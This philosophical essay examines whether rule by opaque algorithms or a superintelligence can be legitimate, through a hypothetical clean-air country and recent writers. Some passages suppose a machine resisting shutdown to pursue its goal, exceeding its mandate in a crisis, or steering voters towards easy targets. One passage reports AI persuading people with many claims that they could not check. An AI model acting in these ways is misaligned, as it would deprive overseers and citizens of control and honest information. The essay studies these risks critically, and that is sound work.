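Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public, not by itself. His account fits two contrasting cases. If a storm destroyed the cement works, the owner might never learn why it hit hers and missed her rival's, but nobody would call the storm illegitimate. If a minister closed the works and refused to give a reason, the owner would have a serious complaint.

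The clean-air referendum supports his view. Nobody knows why millions of people voted as they did, so the vote was opaque too. Many people would still accept its result, because they don't think voters in a secret ballot owe each other their reasons.

Volkov then claims, more surprisingly, that algorithms do not seem to be bound by these obligations and rights in the relevant sense. The standards people use to condemn secretive officials would therefore have less force against opaque machines. This is hard to accept while people are still in charge of the machines. If a government owes the owner an explanation, it can't end that duty by giving the job to something that can't explain itself. Similarly, an employer who must give reasons for dismissals couldn't escape that duty by rolling dice to decide whom to dismiss.

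Danaher considers whether the designers are the real rulers and the duties fall on them, but finds little comfort in the idea. Giving political power to programmers would be a kind of epistocracy, which has its own problems, and the programmers may not understand their system either.

Volkov's claim is more plausible for a system that no person controls, because there may be nobody who owes the owner an explanation. But that wouldn't give the system a right to close her works. The storm broke no duty, and it had no right to rule anyone. If an algorithm can't owe people reasons, it may not be the kind of thing that can have a moral right to govern them. Volkov concludes only that critics must find new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

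### What a competent citizen must be able to check

Lazar places the duty to explain on the people who hold power, so his argument doesn't depend on whether a machine can have duties. He defines power as one-way control, in which some people can shape the lives of others who can't do the same to them. This threatens freedom, equality and a community's ability to govern itself. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that people may use algorithmic power if they pursue justified ends through legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. He uses "legitimacy" to refer to how people exercise power, which is narrower than the moral right to rule, and "authority" to refer to who may exercise it.

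Lazar derives a publicity requirement from these standards. The people who authorise power must be able to determine that those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Suppose a town appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of the result. The next day a stranger says he is a constable and orders you to pick up a wrapper that you didn't drop. He may be telling the truth, but neither of you can show it. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give its constables authority and failed.

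To satisfy the requirement, those who govern must be able to explain their decision systems to any reasonably competent citizen. They owe this mainly to the political community, not just to the people a decision affects. Even if closing the works was the right decision, other citizens could object that they can't tell whether anyone is abusing the power they granted. Lazar wants explanations to be available when people ask, but he doesn't require the government to explain every decision in advance or publish the technical workings of its models. Where little is at stake for each individual, explaining the system as a whole may be enough.

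The clean-air government could do a lot of this. It could publish the system's training data, so that people could object if it included private medical records. It could also publish the weight the system gives each home, since Lazar wants the value judgements in a design made public. A public log could show who built the system, who approved each change and who authorised them to do so.

Engineers could also show how easily a decision could have gone the other way. Suppose they trained twenty equally accurate versions of the system, and eleven closed the owner's works while nine closed the dirtier one. The owner would learn that the choice was close to a coin toss, without anyone having to interpret the numbers inside the model.

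Another method is to change one fact and run the system again, as with the union figures. Chomanski objects that people need technical skill to judge whether such tests are trustworthy, so the tests only replace one need for expertise with another. But such a test takes much less skill than working out how ten thousand measurements interact, and a rival expert can repeat it.

Lazar's other demands are harder to meet. He wants decisions to follow clear rules that people know in advance, and to rest on causes where correlation isn't enough. One of his examples is Robodebt, an automated scheme that told thousands of Australians to repay welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that it had averaged people's incomes, which it should not have done. This is a strong argument for disclosure. But income averaging is a simple rule that anyone can understand once it is disclosed, and the clean-air files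 contain no such rule.

The kind of measure the system issues also matters. The early-morning lorry ban is itself a clear public rule that drivers can plan around. Parliaments don't follow a known formula when they decide which laws to pass, and few people think they should. Closing one person's business is more like the bail and credit decisions that Lazar discusses, where the person affected has an obvious interest in knowing what rule was applied to her.

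Lazar has a good answer to the point that human minds are opaque too. An official can explain what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her without analysing her private motives, and others can check her account against the files. The bail judges' stated reasons were unreliable, but a court of appeal could still examine the evidence and the procedure.

*Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, 2022) also denies that accuracy and efficiency are enough for democratic legitimacy. It focuses on publicity, which requires access to a government's reasons and not just the information about how it makes decisions that transparency provides. On Abiri's account of the paper, an authority must be able to connect its decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the people affected can understand. Handing over every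 number in the model would be very transparent, but it wouldn't meet this test. The government would have to tell the owner something like "your dust reaches 80,000 people, and the law tells us to close the works whose closure saves most lives".

### Can people authorise what they don't understand?

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) presents a thought experiment in which a computer called Landru makes all the laws. Landru studies what everyone wants, and most people agree that its policies are far better than the politicians' were. The public votes to let it decide everything after a politician ignores its advice with bad results. Slater stipulates that citizens would favour its laws if they were fully informed, but still thinks something is missing because citizens don't authorise the laws.

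Slater compares this with an assistant who buys new furniture without asking. Her employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if he would have ordered the same furniture. If he had told her to make such decisions herself, she wouldn't have wronged him, but he still wouldn't have made the decision. Slater thinks this matters for a country because he values autonomy, which he understands as being the author of your own life. He argues that people are authors of what happens only if they are responsible for it, and that they can't be responsible for decisions they know nothing about. He concludes that the public can't authorise a decision without being sufficiently informed, and that it has to give its authorisation regularly, so a single vote to hand everything over isn't enough.

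Slater allows that in some contexts the public may only have to indicate a general direction, which sounds a lot like the clean-air referendum. But he says that complete ignorance of the policies and the reasons for them is incompatible with responsibility, and that nobody could authorise the decisions of a black-box Landru. The best way to reconcile these remarks is probably to say that a general direction can authorise only some decisions. It might authorise a two-hour lorry ban but not the demolition of 3,000 homes.

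Slater concludes that the public needs explainable AI, meaning systems that explain how they reach their conclusions, but his argument doesn't quite establish this. To take responsibility for closing the works, citizens need to know the case for closing it, which is separate from what led the system to select it. Independent epidemiologists might be able to give them that case, as they might for an appeals tribunal. Similarly, a minister can take responsibility for following a hunch her adviser can't explain, if she has checked that the advice is good on its merits. Slater says that not every citizen has to understand the explanation, as long as some can explain it to the rest, and epidemiologists could do this for the case for closure.

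Lazar would object that a good case for a decision only justifies it, and that citizens must also know how the powerful reached it. Otherwise they can't rule out that a quirk produced a good decision this year and will produce a harmful one next year. This worry is smaller when outsiders check the case for every closure before it takes effect, because they would probably catch a harmful closure.

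Lazar also argues that a country loses some self-government by following an unexplained system, even if the system makes no mistakes. Someone who bases every decision on her horoscope, and happens to do well, seems less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair to the clean-air system, because the horoscope reader was merely lucky. She would be sensible to listen to an astrologer who had passed twenty-eight tests out of thirty. But she still couldn't explain why she lived as she did, so Lazar's argument would still apply.

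### Explaining the rules instead of each decision

A government that can't explain individual decisions can still publish the principles it wants its system to follow. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Building on this method, Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that citizens draft such a document through public hearings and assemblies, and that developers be required to train their models on it. He thinks this would make the system as a whole less opaque, because people could read its principles and argue about them. Published principles do much less to explain individual decisions. Even if the clean-air constitution required the system to compare every closure with the alternatives, the owner wouldn't know why the comparison went against her.

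In his later paper, Abiri accepts that governments can't always explain each decision. He suggests that they publish stable principles, send people a short, plain-language letter when a decision has serious consequences, and offer an impartial review. If the system is opaque, an honest letter could give the case for closing the works but couldn't explain what led the system to choose closure. The letter would have to make that clear, or the owner might think she had been given that explanation.

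Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense of public belief, so when he calls opacity a defect of legitimacy, he means that people are unlikely to accept a system whose reasons they can't see, even if its decisions are accurate. He cites research in China which found that the outward forms of law made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to respondents, though fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri recognises that organisations could adopt such forms for show, which he calls "legitimacy-washing".

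These writers would require different explanations from the clean-air government:

| Writer | The goal | Evidence of reliability | Reasons for a particular measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Necessary, but not enough | Not enough | People must be able to examine the factors behind the system's choices, but not every detail |
| Chomanski | Desirable | Can be enough if the system clearly outdecides people | Desirable, but better results can outweigh their absence |
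| Volkov | Matters where a right or duty requires it | Matters where a right or duty requires it | Matter where a right or duty requires them |
| Lazar | Necessary, including hidden value judgements | Necessary, including how fragile decisions are | Available on request when much is at stake, without technical detail |
| Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg | Part of the rules that a decision must rest on | Not enough | Necessary, in terms of facts and rules |
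| Slater | Sometimes enough | Not enough | Usually necessary, including why the measure beats the alternatives |
| Abiri | Necessary, as published principles | Not enough | A short letter for serious decisions, with a right to review |

Parliament could meet many of these demands by letting the system issue only general rules, rather than orders about particular factories. One rule might be "close any factory that emits more than fifty tonnes of fine dust a year within ten kilometres of a city". An owner could check whether the rule covered her factory and whether the government had closed every other factory it covered, even if nobody knew why the system chose fifty tonnes.

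But general rules would fit each case less precisely. If the best rules saved 9,700 lives a year and the best individual measures saved 10,000, the country would give up 300 lives a year so that people could see which rules applied to them. Someone who accepts Chomanski's weak condition could reasonably refuse to give up those lives. Danaher also weighs comprehension against results, so he would have to say how many lives comprehension is worth.

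## What could be lost if a superintelligence always chose better means?

Explanations, appeals and repeat votes are useful largely because they can catch mistakes. Suppose the clean-air country replaces its system with a superintelligence that makes no such mistakes. It always finds better measures than any minister, panel or electorate could, respects every side constraint, and pursues the ends people voted for, but its reasoning is as opaque as the old system's.

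Present AI falls well short of a superintelligence that always chooses better means. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions eventually but concedes that current models lack stable preferences, make things up and struggle with long tasks. AI has already overtaken human experts at some narrower skills, including persuasion by text, which could affect how people vote on which ends to pursue.

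### What a people does for itself

Someone who still objects to the superintelligence has to name a loss that good results don't make up for. Donahue (2025) tries to do this in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to it.

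Several objections to rule by experts are mostly complaints about human experts, so they give little reason to object to a machine that nobody has rigged. Estlund's complaint about ranking citizens has much less force when the ruler isn't a citizen. Another common worry is that educated voters, who are richer than average, would look after people like themselves, but a machine belongs to no social class. Sceptics also doubt that anyone can identify the wise, but a machine with a long public record might be easier to identify than a wise person.

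Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as a group, enough opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Under AI rule, a nurse could still be heroic and a father patient, but citizens would have little chance to do something admirable together through politics, such as ending slavery or providing free health care for the poor.

The argument seems to need three premises: a people's moral achievements are valuable, a people achieves something only if its own decisions help bring it about, and under any epistocracy those decisions belong to somebody or something else. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* supports the second premise by describing democracy as a process of collective decision, which involves collective agency and accountability. Accountability means that if a country can take credit for ending an injustice,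 it can also be blamed for having tolerated it for so long.

The loss Donahue describes grows as the gap in ability widens. Officials may still contribute half the good ideas if a machine is only slightly better than their ministry, but if it is vastly better, almost any change they make to its plan will make the plan worse.

But a wider gap also means that acting on his objection would do more harm. Suppose human experts would save 7,000 lives a year and the superintelligence would save 10,000. If the country kept the job for the sake of its own moral record, 3,000 more people would die every year, and those deaths would be a terrible mark on that record. Handing over the job might be the most admirable thing the country could do.

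Donahue could reply that a record builds up over decades and across all of politics, so a country can hand over air pollution and achieve something elsewhere. But the same calculation will come up in other areas. The country hands over air pollution first, then road safety, then hospitals, each time for a good reason, until it has little left to achieve on its own.

### Is choosing the ends achievement enough?

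In the clean-air country, people still choose the ends, and choosing an end can be a great moral achievement. Much of the difficulty in the campaign against slavery was getting people to see that slavery was wrong and agree to end it. People still admire the abolitionists for doing this, even though lawyers drafted the laws.

Voting to halve deaths from air pollution is a much smaller achievement, because hardly anyone favours dirty air. The voters did agree to spend up to 40 billion dollars, but better means make even that sacrifice smaller. If a superintelligence could halve the deaths for two billion, people would have to give up almost nothing.

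Americans take pride in the moon landing, although most of them only paid taxes towards it. The engineers and astronauts were mostly Americans, so it makes sense to say that the country did it. If a machine had designed the rocket and planned the mission, the country's part would have been to want to go and to pay for it.

Some choices stay difficult however good the means are. Voters might have to decide whether to let a hundred more people die each year so that 3,000 families could keep their homes. A country that spent a winter arguing about this, listened to the families and then decided would have achieved something significant. A series of hard decisions about conflicting ends might therefore be enough of an achievement, though a single vote on a target probably is not. This is another reason to return such conflicts to the public, even if the machine could predict the result.

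Even if people lose something when a machine chooses the means, the machine could still have the right to choose them. Similarly, a government could leave its people with little to be proud of and still have the right to collect taxes. Donahue calls epistocracy fundamentally flawed and offers his objection as a reason to value democracy.

### Rulers and ruled of comparable ability

Donahue's objection would apply even if citizens could check everything the superintelligence did. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a preprint from April 2026, is about what follows if they can't. Rost claims that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can assess a minister's reasons, contest her decisions and judge her record because they think much as she does. He argues that without this similarity, some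 basic requirements of good government are not met.

He applies the claim to an imagined institution much like the clean-air country's. A superintelligence has authority over one defined area, other levels of government keep everything else, people can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then asks whether it meets six conditions:

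| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The arrangement meets defensible conditions for political authority | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It has to justify its actions and can face penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
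| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't cope | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | The rest of government keeps working if it breaks | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would affect any version of the institution. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the right tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Engineers might solve the first problem, so he counts only the second as a structural failure of legitimacy.

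He also argues that a wide enough gap makes several safeguards fail together. A central bank can keep its reasoning secret and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. With a superintelligence, accountability, non-domination and legitimacy all depend on whether its overseers can evaluate what it does, so all three weaken if they can't.

These findings come from a conceptual argument, not data, and some are stronger than others. The proposal fails on resilience largely because Rost imagines a single system, as he more or less admits when he says that several systems checking each other might help. He also concedes that existing institutions don't perfectly satisfy all six conditions, yet he treats failing any one of them as enough to reject a proposal, a standard that would also rule out most governments' central banks.

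Rost considers the objection that he rigged the result by taking conditions from democratic theory and applying them to something that, by definition, people can't understand. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results when applied to existing institutions. But he tests each condition on a different institution, using sentencing software for legitimacy, central banks for accountability and Roman dictators for corrigibility. Because he never tests one institution against all six conditions, he doesn't really show that they work independently in ordinary government, and his claim that they fail together requires this.

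The finding about legitimacy depends on the further assumption that better decisions come from reasoning humans couldn't follow. Some might, but many good ideas are hard to find and easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number takes a long time, but multiplying them to check the answer takes almost none. It might take a superintelligence to notice that moving one bus depot would save sixty lives a year, but epidemiologists could then check the wind and traffic data. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's measures people could check in this way.

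Rost argues more convincingly that instrumentalists have a problem too. To judge a ruler by results, people need good measures of those results. If a machine understands the measures much better than its overseers do, it may be the only one able to tell whether the measures still reflect what people care about. A philosopher can stipulate that the clean-air machine is reliable, but citizens need evidence, and the wider the gap in understanding, the more of that evidence may have to come from the machine. A wider gap therefore weakens objections based on the machine's mistakes but strengthens those based on people's inability to check it.

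### Who is persuading the voters?

Citizens who can't check the means might take comfort in having chosen the ends, provided they made up their own minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI could beat skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, after which people rated their agreement again.

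The human persuaders had every encouragement. Some had done best in a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people, and 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The third brought in professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. Compared with the control conversation, the persuaders shifted opinion by these amounts:

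| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control, while canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

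The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader said something false.

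When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign.

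A small, fading effect is less reassuring in a referendum than in an opinion poll, because a temporary shift in opinion could produce a lasting mandate. Suppose 45% of the clean-air voters support a target, and a fifth of its opponents have conversations like these on the eve of the vote. If 48% of those opponents change sides and no one else does, support rises to just over 50% and the target passes. Most of them might change back within a year, but the target would last for ten. This calculation is rough, because some people change their minds without persuasion and the other side would have an AI too.

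A machine that pursues whatever ends people vote for has an incentive to influence the vote if its objective is to meet the voters' targets, because it will succeed more often when they choose easy ones. A country could try to prevent this by forbidding the machine from discussing targets before a vote. But the machine has the best estimates of what each target would require, and voters need those estimates to choose sensibly.

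Fact-checking doesn't solve this problem, because in one conversation the machine could tell a voter 37 true things about children's lungs and nothing about the 3,000 homes. A better safeguard would be to have rival systems argue for different targets while independent experts check what each leaves out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying such systems could still bias the debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

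The government could also limit official systems to short, slow messages, since that removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. This might work for current models, whose advantage comes from volume. Nobody has tested it on a superintelligence, which might write fifty words more persuasive than anything a debater could write. The vote on ends can therefore stay reasonably independent only if somebody protects it, which may become harder as AI's advantage over people grows.

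### Could the public take the power back?

If voters came to regret the arrangement, they could end it, at least in law. Rost argues that a legal power to override the machine isn't enough unless people can use it in practice.

Voters who tried to switch the machine off might fail because it resisted, even if it was pursuing the target they chose. A machine that aims to halve deaths from air pollution has a reason to stop people from switching it off if more would die without it. So it also has to accept correction, which AI researchers call corrigibility. Designers could give the machine a genuine commitment to accepting limits, but Rost says this only restates the problem of aligning it with human values. They could instead build barriers that no intelligence could get round, but nobody has yet shown that this is possible for a superintelligence. If the barriers held only because the machine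 was too weak to get round them, it wouldn't be the superintelligence the argument assumes.

Rost does not rule out that a capable machine might decide for itself that it is wise to accept correction. That would be welcome, but the people's control would then depend on the machine not changing its mind.

Ancient Rome gave dictators full power in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks the institution worked because a dictator was only somewhat more capable than other Romans, shared their expectations and faced consequences if he stayed on. A superintelligence might meet none of those conditions.

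A superintelligence's powers could also grow without resistance from the machine. Legislators might hand over more power because the first handover went well. In a crisis, the machine might exceed its mandate, and people might forgive it because it succeeded. The limits of its mandate are unclear anyway, since a goal such as clean air depends on transport, heating and farming. Rost points out that each voluntary transfer of power can be democratic even though together they leave elected bodies with little to do.

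Even if the machine would stop as soon as anybody asked, the harm from stopping it might grow until people felt unable to ask. Suppose that at first human experts could save 7,000 lives a year and the machine 10,000, so dismissing it would mean 3,000 more deaths a year. Fifteen years later, the experts have retired, universities have stopped training new ones, and the machine has improved. If humans could now save only 4,000 lives a year and the machine 12,000, dismissing it would mean 8,000 more deaths a year. Someone who thinks the arrangement is wrong in principle would have to argue that ending it was worth those additional deaths.

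People can depend on something and still have some control over it. Patients need medicine, for example, but they can change doctors. A country with several independently built machines could stop using one without losing most of the benefit. Its citizens could still choose which machine to use, though perhaps not whether to use one at all.

To keep that power as well, the country would have to give human administrators regular practice. Suppose they always ran air policy in a tenth of the country. If they remained as good as they were at the start, they would save 700 lives a year there, where the machine would have saved 1,000, so 300 more people would die each year. Once the machine had improved, the difference would be 500. In return, the country would have trained people ready to take over and a rough standard for judging the machine, and citizens would still be achieving something for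 themselves. Many voters would reject this arrangement, especially those who lived in that tenth of the country.

### The case for handing over the ends as well

If a machine governs well and people can't realistically dismiss it, someone will ask why people should still choose the ends. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks people shouldn't choose most of the important ones. He made this case in a personal post while he was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to handle decisions that would come too quickly for people. He wants the AIs in charge to be morally reflective, meaning they would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result.

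This version of the move from better means to better ends adds an argument against leaving people with the final say. He says that telling people the right answer often doesn't change what they do. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely give it up. He expects that voters would ignore a superintelligence that told them the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, so publishing the machine's findings before a vote wouldn't be enough. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

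Like Arneson's mountain example, this supports leaving only the means to the expert, because chess players already agree on what counts as winning.

He has several replies to the charge that letting AIs choose the ends would disenfranchise humanity. Societies already deny children the vote, and he thinks it plausible that voting matters only for its results. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also argues that digital minds may one day have interests that matter morally and may vastly outnumber humans. If so, giving everyone an equal vote would itself transfer power to AIs, and the only way to prevent that would be to disenfranchise most of the population. This argument shows that the principle "the public should choose the ends" leaves open who belongs to the public, though it doesn't show that AIs choose ends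 better.

He sets demanding conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and they should have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, be willing to revise their values and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, he wants a legal process for humans to take power back. On Forethought's podcast, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether to keep that option or give it up and "tie ourselves to the mast". Even a good legal process is less valuable than it sounds, because of the problem of dependence described earlier.

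Testing whether an AI is good at moral philosophy may be the hardest condition to meet. He suggests surveying professional philosophers, but they disagree about many of the questions he wants the AI to answer. Once people trust its ability, he would ask the AI whether its conclusions are objectively true. Moorhouse doubted that having AIs repeatedly evaluate themselves would work well enough.

Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised other problems. One argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI's whole mind, so whoever controlled the ruling AI would control every institution at once. If digital minds could vote, the powerful could create more voters. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI controlled by a corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so it wouldn't be the kind he wants to hand power to. The reader answered that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait until people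 had given it power and then rewrite it. That is a strong answer, because an AI's virtue at the handover doesn't protect it from being rewritten later by whoever controls it.

Another reader doubted that there are any moral truths to find. The essay's fallback is for AIs to seek a compromise among the moral views people would hold after reflection, but he objected that the necessary data about people's values doesn't exist. He was tired of people wrongly telling him why he had voted for Brexit, and he didn't see how even a superintelligence could infer his values from that vote.

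According to another comment, the conditions are in tension with each other. It is unclear why an AI that is safe because it shares human values would adopt a morality that most humans reject, and if it is willing to adopt one, humans have less reason to think it will keep serving them. The clean-air country would have to choose between a machine that carries out the plan its voters picked and one that overrules them when it judges another plan morally better.
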